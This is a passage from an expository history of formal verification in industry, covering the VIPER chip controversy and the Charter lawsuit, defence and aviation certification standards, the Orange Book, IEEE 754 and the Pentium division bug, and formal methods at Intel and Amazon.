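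Cohn then derived what the block model does for every type of instruction, assuming that nobody resets the machine partway through and that memory always replies in time. She also proved that she had not missed any type. She had not yet proved that these effects match the top level. In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (1988), she described the proof as only partially completed.

Addition shows what was missing. Let r and m be two 32-bit words, read as ordinary whole numbers. In the block model, the processor adds them and keeps the last 32 bits. At the top level, it first extends each word to 33 bits by repeating the leftmost bit, which adds 2³² to any word that begins with a 1. It then adds the extended words and keeps the last 32 bits. The two sums before shortening are

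r + m and r + m + k·2³², where k is 0, 1 or 2.

A multiple of 2³² has no effect on the last 32 bits, so the answers agree. A person can see this quickly, but to prove it in HOL, Cohn needed basic theorems about strings of bits that nobody had yet developed. Other operations were much less clear. She stopped after some seven million inferences because money was limited and the result no longer seemed likely to be of much research interest.

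### The chips came first

Manufacturers were already making VIPER chips when Cohn began the first proof, and the chips were on sale before she started on the block model. As far as anyone could tell, the chips did not contain the errors she had found in the models. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn concluded that the manufacturers had probably worked from different design documents. If errors in the models did not reach the chips, proving the models correct gave little assurance about the chips.

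Cohn recommended closer cooperation between designers, verifiers and manufacturers, which would help. But a proof could still only relate two descriptions to each other, leaving both the specification gap and Barwise's gap between model and machine. Cohn, who disclaimed any expertise in reliability, guessed that a design verified only at an abstract level was not yet significantly safer than any other for controlling something very dangerous.

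Advertisers were less careful. One leaflet promised a formal specification "and a proof that the chip conforms to it". An article in a VIPER newsletter went further and claimed that the gate-level design had been proved. Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near that level and thought this claim could be called false. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip".

The researchers had made strong claims too. In November 1987 Kershaw wrote that formal techniques "have shown that the design implies the top-level specification", although Cohn never finished the proof that this required. Kershaw correctly warned on the same page that nobody can prove anything, in the mathematical sense, about a physical object that may wear out, but overstated how far the proof had got. By 1990 Pygott was describing the chain of proofs as an "attempt".

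### The review for NASA

NASA commissioned an independent review from Computational Logic, a company in Austin, Texas. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found that the only finished machine proof linked the top level to the major-state machine. That proof did not help show that the hardware was correct, because no proof connected the major-state machine to anything below it. Cohn's later attempt had bypassed the major-state machine, going straight from the top level to the block model.

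RSRE had relied on a method called intelligent exhaustion to check the gates against the block model. Engineers simulated both descriptions with the same inputs and compared the outputs. They saved time by marking some inputs as unknown. If one input to an AND gate is 0, for example, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test covers both cases. If the tests together cover every combination of inputs, the method is as good as trying them all.

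RSRE ran more than 6,000 such tests and found errors in early designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But its engineers never proved that the tests covered every case. The 32-bit arithmetic unit was too large for the method, so they tested it as eight 4-bit slices and argued informally that the slices worked together. They had also translated the block model by hand from one language to another, with no formal link between the two versions.

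Brock and Hunt also found that the top level described addition only as an operation on rows of bits. Nobody had formally connected that operation to adding integers, so a programmer could not have used the specification to prove that a program adds −3 and 5 correctly.

The reviewers at Computational Logic concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", though engineers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. The company was developing a verified processor of its own, which gave it a reason to be critical. But MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reports that Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft. Nobody had found a fault in the chips, and Kershaw, in a foreword to the published review, accepted that the proof was incomplete but remained confident that the design was correct.

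### The lawsuit

Charter Technologies, a small firm in Worcester, had contracted with the ministry in 1988 to sell VIPER's software tools and had bought a licence to sell equipment for developing VIPER systems. It worked closely with the researchers. According to Dumbill's *Notes on the Viper seminar held at RSRE Malvern* (1989), Charter arranged the seminar that February, and Kershaw chaired it.

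VIPER sold badly. MacKenzie reports that customers preferred processors they knew, even with their bugs, and that VIPER was too slow and simple for many jobs. One defence project used it, as did a system for controlling railway crossings in Australia. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry in the High Court, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by calling it proved.

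Charter might have found this case hard to win. Sales had been poor for reasons unrelated to the proof, and Cohn had found that one of Charter's own brochures promised a proved chip. Still, a small firm could reasonably have relied on what the ministry's experts told it.

Asked about VIPER in Parliament in May 1991, the defence minister Kenneth Carlisle acknowledged a "debate among theoreticians" about whether the chip was proved (Hansard, 1991). He added that nobody had found an error in the design, that its documentation and testing were more rigorous than those of any rival on the market, and that the ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system. The ministry fought the suit. Charter ran out of money before the case reached court, and no court ever ruled on the claim. By late June, members of Parliament were asking about Charter's liquidators (Hansard, 1991).

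In 1987, MacKenzie, Pelaez and Fleck had predicted that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. They reasoned that mathematicians' standards had changed before, since nineteenth-century mathematicians rejected arguments that had satisfied their predecessors. Once companies and regulators depended on proofs, they would have a reason to fight over the standard.

MacKenzie distinguishes formal proofs, which a machine can check, from arguments that convince competent mathematicians, as most published proofs do. After the suit collapsed, Martyn Thomas, the head of the software company Praxis, defended VIPER by appealing to the second conception of proof. He wrote that if only formal proofs count, "most of mathematics is unproven and unprovable".

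Thomas was right about mathematics, but his point does not support the claim that VIPER was proved. RSRE's designers found no obvious errors when they looked over Cohn's results for the block model, but Brock and Hunt quote her judgement that the additions, subtractions and comparisons were "neither obviously correct nor incorrect". A referee at a mathematics journal would not have accepted that as a proof either. Cullyer's pencil-and-paper proof, the kind Thomas defended, was wrong. A judge could probably have decided whether the advertisements were accurate without choosing between the two conceptions of proof.

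The trouble came from people using "verified" to mean different things. Cohn used it to describe a relation between two models under stated assumptions, while sellers applied it to the chip itself. A buyer who needed a processor for a reactor could easily have thought it meant that the design could not fail. Cohn observed that a formal theorem includes its assumptions as explicit conditions, but that people lose them when they summarise the theorem for an advertisement. She wanted anyone who called a system verified to say which levels the proof covered, which behaviours it left out and what it assumed. The word "faithful" could mislead customers of interpretability research in the same way.

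### The ministry defines "proof"

While Charter's suit was pending, the ministry wrote a definition of proof into its rules for buying safety-critical software, Interim Defence Standard 00-55, issued on 5 April 1991. In April 1989 a minister had told Parliament that consultation would settle how far the new standard would make formal methods compulsory (Hansard, 1989). *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) describes the draft released later that year as controversial.

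Defence Standard 00–55, as quoted by MacKenzie, defines a Formal Proof as a sequence of logical formulas in which each is an instance of an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A Rigorous Argument is "at the level of a mathematical argument in the scientific literature" that will undergo peer review. The ministry preferred formal proof and wrote that rigorous argument "is no substitute for it", but allowed rigorous arguments because formal proofs take up so much of skilled people's time. It also provided for exceptions, but Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, read the standard as making formal methods compulsory across a large and influential part of British industry.

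The definition settled Thomas's question, at least for the ministry's suppliers. MacKenzie expected people to keep arguing about the rules of logic. HOL, for instance, uses the law of the excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. Some mathematicians reject this law for infinite collections. MacKenzie knew of no one who had objected to a proof about a computer system on these grounds; VIPER's critics had objected to missing steps.

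In 1997 the Ministry of Defence replaced the interim standard with a full one, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment*. The ministry declared it obsolete in April 2005, expecting a companion standard, 00-56, to guide suppliers instead. As Menon, Hawkins and colleagues explain, the 2007 issue of 00-56 required a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose. A supplier could presumably include a formal proof in that evidence, but would still have to argue that the whole system was safe.

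This did not work as well as the ministry had hoped. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), several attempts to produce the missing guidance on software had failed, and the obsolete standard was still among the most downloaded defence standards. The ministry decided to bring it back, and published a later version, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE)*, in 2021. Suppliers apparently wanted to know in advance what evidence the ministry would accept, which they could not learn from a general request for a convincing argument.

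## Aircraft software and the acceptance of proofs by certifiers

Britain's Ministry of Defence used Defence Standard 00-55 to push its suppliers towards proof, but civil aviation authorities never required it. In 2011 they gained a written rule that lets a manufacturer submit a proof in place of certain tests, nine years after Airbus engineers started using proofs that way.

### The limits of testing

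Aviation rules require that any failure that would bring down an aircraft be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one chance in a billion per flight hour. Rushby (2011) explains where the number comes from in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about ten million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are a hundred ways to lose an aircraft. If each of these failures has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour, the fleet will lose about one aircraft in its lifetime, on average.

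In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to confirm such a rate by testing. Software does not wear out, but a faulty program fails when it receives an input that triggers the fault, and in flight those inputs arrive more or less at random. Let p be the chance that an input causes a failure and K the number of inputs per hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is

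1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

The failure rate per hour is Kp. If it is one in a billion, testers will wait a billion hours on average to see a failure, which is about 114,000 years on one machine or 11,400 years on ten. Even a billion hours without a failure would be fairly weak evidence, since a system with twice that failure rate would run that long without failing about one time in seven.

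Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take some 340,000 years to appear.

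Another idea was to have three teams write the program separately and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing cannot rule out shared failures, because if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

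None of this shows that proof is better. Butler and Finelli pointed out that no feasible experiment could compare formal verification with voting at such low failure rates. Anyone choosing between them therefore has to extrapolate or rely on reasoning, as regulators were already doing with testing.

### What DO-178B measured

DO-178B, published in 1992, was the main standard that American and European authorities used to approve aircraft software. It set objectives for how a company developed and checked its software. Level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, had to meet 66 objectives. Level B had 65, Level C 57 and Level D 28.

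A company starts from the requirements for a whole system, such as fuel management, and derives high-level requirements for the software. It breaks these down into low-level requirements for individual pieces of code, writes the code and compiles it. Reviewers compare the result of each step with that of the previous step, and engineers test the compiled program against both sets of software requirements. The engineers must also check that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. For example, if a Level A program takes some action when the aircraft is on the ground and its speed is low, the tests must show that each of these two conditions can change the outcome by itself.

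Rushby found it puzzling that Level A has only one more objective than Level B, when the failures it guards against must be a hundred times rarer and the objectives concern correctness rather than failure rates. One answer, which Rushby credits to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that checking raises the probability that a program has no dangerous faults and so will never fail dangerously, however long it flies. Nobody can measure that probability, so experts have to judge it.

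DO-178B therefore looked like a formal criterion but rested on consensus. Rushby describes such standards as the product of a social process in which people presumably argue about what evidence makes software safe, then publish the list of evidence without the argument. The safety record was good. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, though the industry's thorough accident investigations and slow pace of change may deserve much of the credit. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The code did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

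Compliance was also expensive. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. Manufacturers therefore had a good reason to try replacing some of the testing with something cheaper.

### Caveat and Astrée at Airbus

Airbus researchers published their first results with formal proof in 1999, and in 2002 the company's engineers began using a tool called Caveat to develop real products. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Caveat applies Floyd and Hoare's method to a C program one function, or small self-contained piece, at a time. An engineer writes each function's conditions on input and output, called its contract, and can help when the tool can't complete a proof.

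Suppose a function limits a requested rudder angle to 25 degrees. If the request is above 25, it returns 25, and otherwise it returns the request unchanged. The contract requires that the result never exceed 25. The tool works backwards from this requirement through each path in the code. On one path the result is exactly 25, and on the other it is the request itself, which is at most 25. The contract therefore holds for every possible request, whereas a unit test, which runs a single function on chosen inputs, might try 24, 25 and 26. Like the first sorting specification, this contract is too weak alone, so the engineer also has to state that the function leaves smaller requests unchanged.

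Airbus called the method unit proof and used it in place of unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A400M and the A350. Engineers still tested how the functions worked together. Caveat could not check the code against the high-level requirements, which were written in ordinary language, or check timing, which depends on the hardware. Unit proof also misses errors in which one function relies on behavior that another does not provide, because Caveat examines each function separately.

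Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because the tool can rerun the proofs automatically after a change. They give no figures for Airbus, and their co-authors include an Airbus employee and people from companies that work on verification tools, so De Millo and colleagues would have called their report the testimony of the verifiers. But Airbus's use of the method on three aircraft is better evidence than a researcher's enthusiasm, because Airbus was paying for the work and could have gone back to unit tests at any time.

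The other tool, Astrée, needs no contracts. It aims to prove that a C program will never have a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact values in a program with a simpler description that covers them all, such as a range. This lets it analyse every possible run at once, but it can cause false alarms. If x lies between −5 and 5, a crude analysis that treats the two factors in x·x as unrelated will compute a range of −25 to 25 for the product. If the program then takes the square root of that product, the analysis will warn about a negative number that can never occur.

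Too many false alarms would make such a tool useless, so Astrée's developers specialised it for the kind of control program that Airbus generates from diagrams. Souyris and colleagues reported in 2009 that Astrée could analyse 500,000 lines of this code with almost no false alarms. Airbus was still validating the tool for future use. The company had previously dealt with run-time errors through coding rules, reviews and some testing.

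Astrée did not officially replace any tests, and Moy and Ledinot write that Airbus did not regard this kind of analysis as an alternative to testing. But Astrée does support the proofs that replaced tests. A program that writes past the end of an array may change an unrelated value, and a contract that Caveat proved may then no longer hold. Souyris and colleagues therefore insist that engineers rule out such errors separately whenever their proof tool does not.

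The only figures that Moy and Ledinot give for savings come from Dassault, which had been experimenting since 2004 with flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. Its engineers had to show that a few hundred conditions, mostly limits on the range of a value, would hold even with abnormal inputs. Checking this by hand took about a person-month for every release. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the conditions, and theorem provers handled the rest. Setting up the analysis also took about a person-month, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release but about a person-month on each later one. The proofs replaced analysis by hand, since Dassault had never checked these conditions by testing.

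### The conditions for credit

DO-178B mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative, but left each company to persuade the authorities. Rushby explains that this was hard because an applicant had to show that a new method served the intent of the objective it replaced, and the standard rarely stated the intent. For example, the rule that tests must exercise the code makes engineers test thoroughly. Because engineers must derive those tests from the requirements, the rule also forces them to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A proof could easily replace the testing without serving these other two purposes.

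DO-178C, issued in late 2011, left most of the standard unchanged but added a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Companies could now use proof for a few objectives or for many without arguing for an exception. The subgroup that wrote the supplement had set out its main conditions in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 paper by Brown, Delseny and colleagues.

The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. A sound tool may raise false alarms, but a tool that misses some bugs cannot earn this credit, even if it finds many others. The company must also state and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can produce.

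People still have to review whether the formal statement matches the informal requirement. A formal model usually leaves things out, which is acceptable as long as anything proved about the model is also true of the real system. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) gives the example of a power supply with inputs x, y and z. Input x turns the power on and z turns it off, but y can also affect it. If a modeller leaves out y and assumes that only x can restore the power, the model will support a proof that the power stays off after z until the next x, even though y may restore it sooner in the real system. A safe simplification would allow the power to come back on without x.

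A proof does not run the code, so it cannot show which parts of the code the tests have exercised. DO-333 replaces that check with four others. Engineers must verify each requirement completely, along with any assumptions. They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and that each output depends only on the inputs it should. Finally, they must use review or some other non-formal analysis to look for code that serves no requirement. Moy and Ledinot warn that formal methods cannot solve the general problem of finding missing requirements.

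The proof tool itself needs approval, which the industry calls qualification. For Caveat this meant running it on a representative set of cases and checking that it gave the expected answers. Airbus's case for replacing tests with Caveat's proofs therefore rested partly on tests of Caveat. Because one tool serves many programs, users have many chances to notice its mistakes, which makes this reliance on testing less circular than it may seem. Later researchers looked for stronger assurance. NASA's *DO 330 case studies* cover a trial qualification of a model checker, a tool that explores every state a design can reach. As part of that project, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) studied whether it would be enough to qualify a separate program that checks the model checker's proofs. This program would play much the same role as the small core of a proof assistant.

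Caveat analyses source code, but aircraft run compiled code, so Airbus also examined the compiler's output to make sure that the proved properties still held.

The supplement does not allow proof to replace all testing. Brown and colleagues write that testing "will always remain mandatory", partly for a practical reason. Souyris and colleagues explain that manufacturers often design new flight computers along with a new aircraft, and that running many software tests on them also reveals hardware faults. A company that replaced those tests with proofs could miss such faults.

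### Who wrote the rule

The committee revising DO-178B first met in March 2005. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that publish the standard, ran it jointly. According to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), the committee planned to finish in 2008. The full committee approved the formal-methods supplement in 2010, and publication took until late 2011.

Joyce, a member of the subgroup on formal methods, lists 25 people who served on it at one stage. Duncan Brown of Aero Engine Controls and Kelly Hayhurst of NASA chaired it. The other members included employees of Airbus, Dassault, Eurocopter and Rockwell Collins, researchers from the University of York and the French laboratory Onera, and people from companies that sold verification tools. The American and European aviation regulators each had one member. Many members therefore stood to gain if proof earned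 credit, though the regulators took part throughout and the meetings were open to the public.

They also had real cases to work from. Joyce writes that Airbus had earned credit for proofs on the A380, although persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". Other companies had complained that there were no objective criteria for judging projects that used formal methods. In *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, Wiels describes certification as a negotiation between company and authorities throughout an aircraft's development. The supplement turned the outcome of some of those negotiations into a general rule, so that the next applicant would not have to start from nothing.

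Joyce still did not know what evidence of soundness a company should give an authority, or how it could show that a model left out only what was safe to leave out. The subgroup had also concluded that a company could not yet practically combine proof and testing to show that it had covered a single component. A company that proved most of a component might therefore still have to test nearly all of it. After publication, Cofer and Miller's *DO 333 case studies* applied three kinds of formal method to an example flight-guidance system to show applicants what acceptable evidence might look like.

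### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense had tried to create demand for proof by requiring it. In August 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which ranked the security of computer systems from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). The department mainly wanted systems that people with different security clearances could share. Such a system had to stop users from reading files above their clearance and programs from copying secret data to where less trusted users could read it.

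For A1, a company had to use an approved verification tool to show that the system's specification obeyed a mathematical model of these rules, but it did not have to prove that the code met the specification. A planned higher class, A2, would have required this second proof, but it was never introduced because the work was too slow. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) cites an estimate that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, 10,000 lines would take one person between about 1,700 and 5,000 working days.

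Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof", because one team could write the code while another proved things about a separate specification. This happened on one project at the System Development Corporation, where the code changed while the specification stayed the same, and the verifiers ended up deriving their specification from the code. Peter Neumann of SRI defended design proofs as a way to find flaws early, since proving code against a wrong specification would be pointless. This justifies doing the proofs, but a buyer of an A1 system still had no proof that the running program was secure.

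*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, only four of them at A1. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to get the rating, but Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When the company considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with the class below, and Honeywell dropped the formal work. The System Development Corporation's Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

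Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing a secure operating system for its VAX computers and had it running at customers' sites by late 1989, but then cancelled the product. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there were too few buyers. Export controls would have blocked many foreign sales, and customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. Government agencies often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement, because less secure systems were cheaper and more up to date.

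That was probably the biggest difference from aviation. Airbus had to verify its software with or without proofs, and no airline could waive the requirement, so a proof that replaced tests could save money. A company seeking an A1 rating took on extra cost and delay for customers who could buy something else. The pace of change also mattered. New generations of aircraft appear every ten or twenty years, while the VAX system was out of date before it was finished.

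The Orange Book did not settle what its criteria meant. An early draft named real systems as examples of each class, but these were removed, and evaluators had to interpret the text without them. Lipner describes an online forum where evaluators and companies discussed the criteria from 1985 to 2000, in more than 2,500 entries. They disagreed, for instance, about which objects inside a computer needed access controls. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Aviation manufacturers and regulators had much of their argument about what their criteria meant before they published DO-333, when they could still change the text.

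## Why Intel and Amazon adopted formal proof

Intel took up formal methods in the 1990s and Amazon from 2011, although no regulator required Intel to prove that its processors divide correctly or Amazon to check the designs of its storage systems. Intel had an advantage over the designers of VIPER because the computer industry had already agreed in writing on the right answers.

### Agreeing on an arithmetic

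Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Most results have too many digits to fit, so the machine rounds them. In the 1970s each manufacturer had its own rounding rules. MacKenzie cites a compound-interest problem that four types of calculator answered differently, with results ranging from about $293,500 to about $334,900.

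William Kahan, a mathematician at Berkeley, collected and publicised such anomalies. In 1976 Intel hired him to help design the arithmetic of a new chip. Kahan told the interviewer Charles Severance that he first thought of copying the VAX, a popular computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), but Intel wanted the best arithmetic possible. In September 1977 a committee of the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, began work on a common standard. Any standard it chose would favour companies whose machines already followed it.

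The final choice was between DEC's arithmetic and a proposal from Kahan, his student Jerome Coonen and Harold Stone of IBM. Their proposal was close to what Intel was already building. Cody points out in *Analysis of Proposals for the Floating-Point Standard* that the rival proposals shared many details. The fiercest argument was about underflow, which happens when a result is too small for the machine's ordinary format.

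In the basic format that Kahan's group proposed, the smallest ordinary positive number, s, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. If a program subtracts X = s from Y = 1.5s, the difference, 0.5s, is smaller than s. DEC's machines replaced any such result with zero, so Y − X came out as zero even though X and Y differed, and adding X back gave s instead of 1.5s. Under Kahan's scheme, called gradual underflow, the machine stores numbers below s with fewer significant digits. It can store 0.5s exactly, so adding X back gives 1.5s.

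DEC's defenders had examples too, such as multiplying one of these shortened numbers by a large one, which may give a result that looks ordinary but has only one correct binary digit. The proposal tried to signal an error in such cases, but did so erratically. Multiplying three quarters of s by 5 or 8 signalled an error, while multiplying it by 6 did not. Gradual underflow was also harder to build and possibly slower.

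Neither side could prove that its scheme was better, because a machine with finitely many numbers has to break some law of ordinary arithmetic, and mathematics alone can't settle which one to give up. Practical demonstrations probably helped Kahan more than the examples did. Intel got gradual underflow working in a prototype, and one of Kahan's students built a processor board that performed it on DEC's own VAX. An expert whom DEC had hired to study the question gave gradual underflow qualified support. Geography may also have helped, since Mary Payne of DEC observed that most of the committee's active members came from the San Francisco Bay area, where it had held all but one of its meetings.

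In spring 1980 the proposal won the two-thirds majority it needed. The IEEE approved it as Standard 754 in March 1985, little changed from an early draft, according to *One for the history books*. As more machines followed the standard, more programmers relied on it, so manufacturers had a reason to comply whatever they thought of gradual underflow. For operations such as division, the standard requires the exact answer, correctly rounded, which is a shorter specification than anyone could have written for the French railway payroll.

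### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, divided about twice as fast as the previous processor, the 486, because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one. As in long division, each step estimates the next digit from the divisor and the current remainder. The Pentium's method allows negative digits, so a later step can correct an estimate that was slightly too high. In decimal, for example, 29 could come out as three tens minus one.

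A rough estimate is enough, so the chip looked it up in a table of 2,048 cells, using only the leading digits of the remainder and divisor. The designers put 0 in the cells that no division should reach. But five cells that divisions could reach also contained 0 instead of 2, and the method cannot recover from an error that large.

Intel blamed a script that had left out the five entries while copying the table into the chip's design. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table from the chip's transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The pattern of missing entries suggests a mathematical mistake instead. To save time, the Pentium adds up only part of the remainder before using the table, so it sometimes reads one row too low. Designers must lower some boundaries between digits to allow for this. The top boundary, between the 2s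 and the unused cells, should have stayed in place, but Intel seems to have lowered it too. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected this.

About one random division in nine billion goes wrong. Pratt points out that testers usually try to exercise every reachable part of a design, so nobody would write a test for a cell that everyone believed was unreachable. Intel eventually fixed the bug by putting 2 in all the unused cells on that side of the table, which removed the jagged boundary and made the circuit about a third smaller.

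Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, discovered the Pentium's division flaw while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) recalls that one of his totals disagreed with a published value in June 1994. He spent months searching his own program and found a bug in his compiler. In October, results from a Pentium and a 486 still disagreed, and he traced the difference to 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. He got the same wrong answer in other programming languages and on a Pentium on display in an office-supply shop.

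Intel had found the fault around May through its own tests and quietly corrected the design, but considered the fault too trivial to list as an error. When Nicely called, its support staff had no explanation after six days, so he emailed about a dozen people and magazines. The story reached the trade press on 7 November and CNN about two weeks later. Intel would replace chips only for customers who could persuade its engineers that they needed the accuracy. It calculated that a typical user would encounter the fault once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, calculated that some customers could encounter it every few days, and stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. About a week later Intel offered to replace every faulty chip, and in January it announced a charge of $475 million.

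The two estimates differed so much because the error rate depends heavily on which numbers are divided. Pratt found that when a program divided whole numbers below 100, each reduced by a millionth, about one answer in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Nicely still thought Intel's estimate was closer to the truth for ordinary users, and Shirriff knows of nobody else who noticed the fault in actual use. But any owner of a faulty Pentium could reproduce it by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, while the chip returned 1.33374. Ken Shoemaker, who worked on the chip, suggested that the outcry was so strong because owners could reproduce the fault themselves.

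Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, gave another account of the cause, which is probably wrong. He said engineers shrank a table inherited from the 486 and had a proof that the change was safe, so the testers did not check it thoroughly. But Shirriff points out that the 486 had no such table, and that the Pentium's circuit had unused rows that anyone trying to save space could have removed. The fault is therefore weak evidence for Pratt's warning that proofs checked by hand create false confidence.

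### Proofs against the standard

John Harrison, an Intel engineer, later verified arithmetic for the company's Itanium processors. In *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, Harrison (2006) notes that an adder may have 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. The Itanium calculated square roots with short programs built from simpler instructions. These programs easily get close to the right answer, but the floating-point standard requires correct rounding, which is much harder to guarantee.

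Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits. If the true root is 1.4149, the correct answer is 1.41. A program that calculates 1.4151 before its final rounding will return 1.42, although it was off by only 0.0002. The two values lie on opposite sides of 1.415, the midpoint between the neighbouring numbers 1.41 and 1.42. Let a be the input and S the program's value before the final rounding. Harrison needed to show that √a and S never fall on opposite sides of a midpoint, and for this it is enough that every midpoint m satisfies

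|√a − S| < |√a − m|.

A general limit on the program's error proves this for most inputs. The rest have roots extremely close to a midpoint, and Harrison found them by solving equations in whole numbers. One example is

2²⁵n = k² − 7,

where n represents the digits of the input and k those of the midpoint. The left side is even, so k must be odd. Writing k as 2j + 1 and dividing by 2 gives

2²⁴n = 2j² + 2j − 3.

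The left side is even and the right side is odd, so the equation has no solution and no difficult input of this kind exists. Other equations do have solutions, which Harrison checked individually. He did all this in HOL Light, a relative of the proof assistant that Cohn had used on VIPER, so a machine also checked that the list of difficult inputs was complete.

The committee's standard defined what the proof had to establish. Harrison still had to translate the standard into logic, and could have made a mistake in the translation, but he did not have to find out what customers wanted from a square root. The committee had chosen gradual underflow by vote, and the proof could not show that this choice was wise. The proof assistant checked whether Intel's programs met the standard.

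Harrison's proofs assumed that the underlying instructions worked. "Proving my assumptions is someone else's job," he wrote on one slide. VIPER's proofs had the same layered structure, but the lower layers were missing. Still, Harrison's work had benefits that De Millo and colleagues had not expected of a verification. While formalising a published theorem about division, Harrison and his colleagues noticed that one of its conditions was stricter than necessary. Harrison reports in *Formal verification of IA-64 division algorithms* that the better understanding gained from the proofs made some of the algorithms significantly more efficient.

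### Amazon's design models

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage, and keeps copies of customers' data on several machines in case one fails. Suppose a service confirms that a file is saved once one machine has it, and then copies it to a second machine. If the first machine is destroyed before the copy is made, the customer loses the file despite the confirmation. This failure is easy to see because it takes only three steps, but real services have many more machines and messages, and at millions of requests a second even very unlikely sequences of events eventually happen.

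Chris Newcombe, an engineer at AWS, was dissatisfied that systems the company considered successful still had faults. At first he shared the common view that formal methods worked only on tiny problems. He reconsidered after learning that Pamela Zave had used a modelling language to find serious bugs in Chord, an award-winning MIT design for sharing data among many computers. He eventually chose Leslie Lamport's language TLA+. Engineers use it to describe the steps a design allows, the failures it may face, and a rule that must always hold, such as that the system never loses confirmed data. A model checker then looks for any order of events that breaks the rule.

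*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2015) describes Amazon's first big success. Tim Rath had designed the part of the DynamoDB database that copies data between machines. He had tested it with simulated failures and written detailed informal proofs, which caught several early bugs. He then learned TLA+ and modelled the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could make the system lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, which took at least 35 steps to trigger.

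Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, modelled an algorithm with a known bug that had been discovered only after months of testing. He took two weeks to learn TLA+ and write the model, and the checker found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a repair, but the checker showed that the problem could still occur. A stronger repair passed the check. This case is especially good evidence because the engineers knew in advance which bug the tool should find. In another case, two engineers wrote very different models of the same algorithm and found the same critical bug.

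When engineers heard about TLA+, they usually asked how anyone could know that the finished code matched the checked design. Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know". The proof of seL4 covers the kernel's code, whereas Amazon's engineers checked a model they had written by hand, and only for a system of limited size. A programmer could still make a mistake when turning the design into code. The models also left out some kinds of failure. For example, when a server slows down, customers' programs may repeat their requests, which slows it further until it is useless, even though it has broken no rule in the model.

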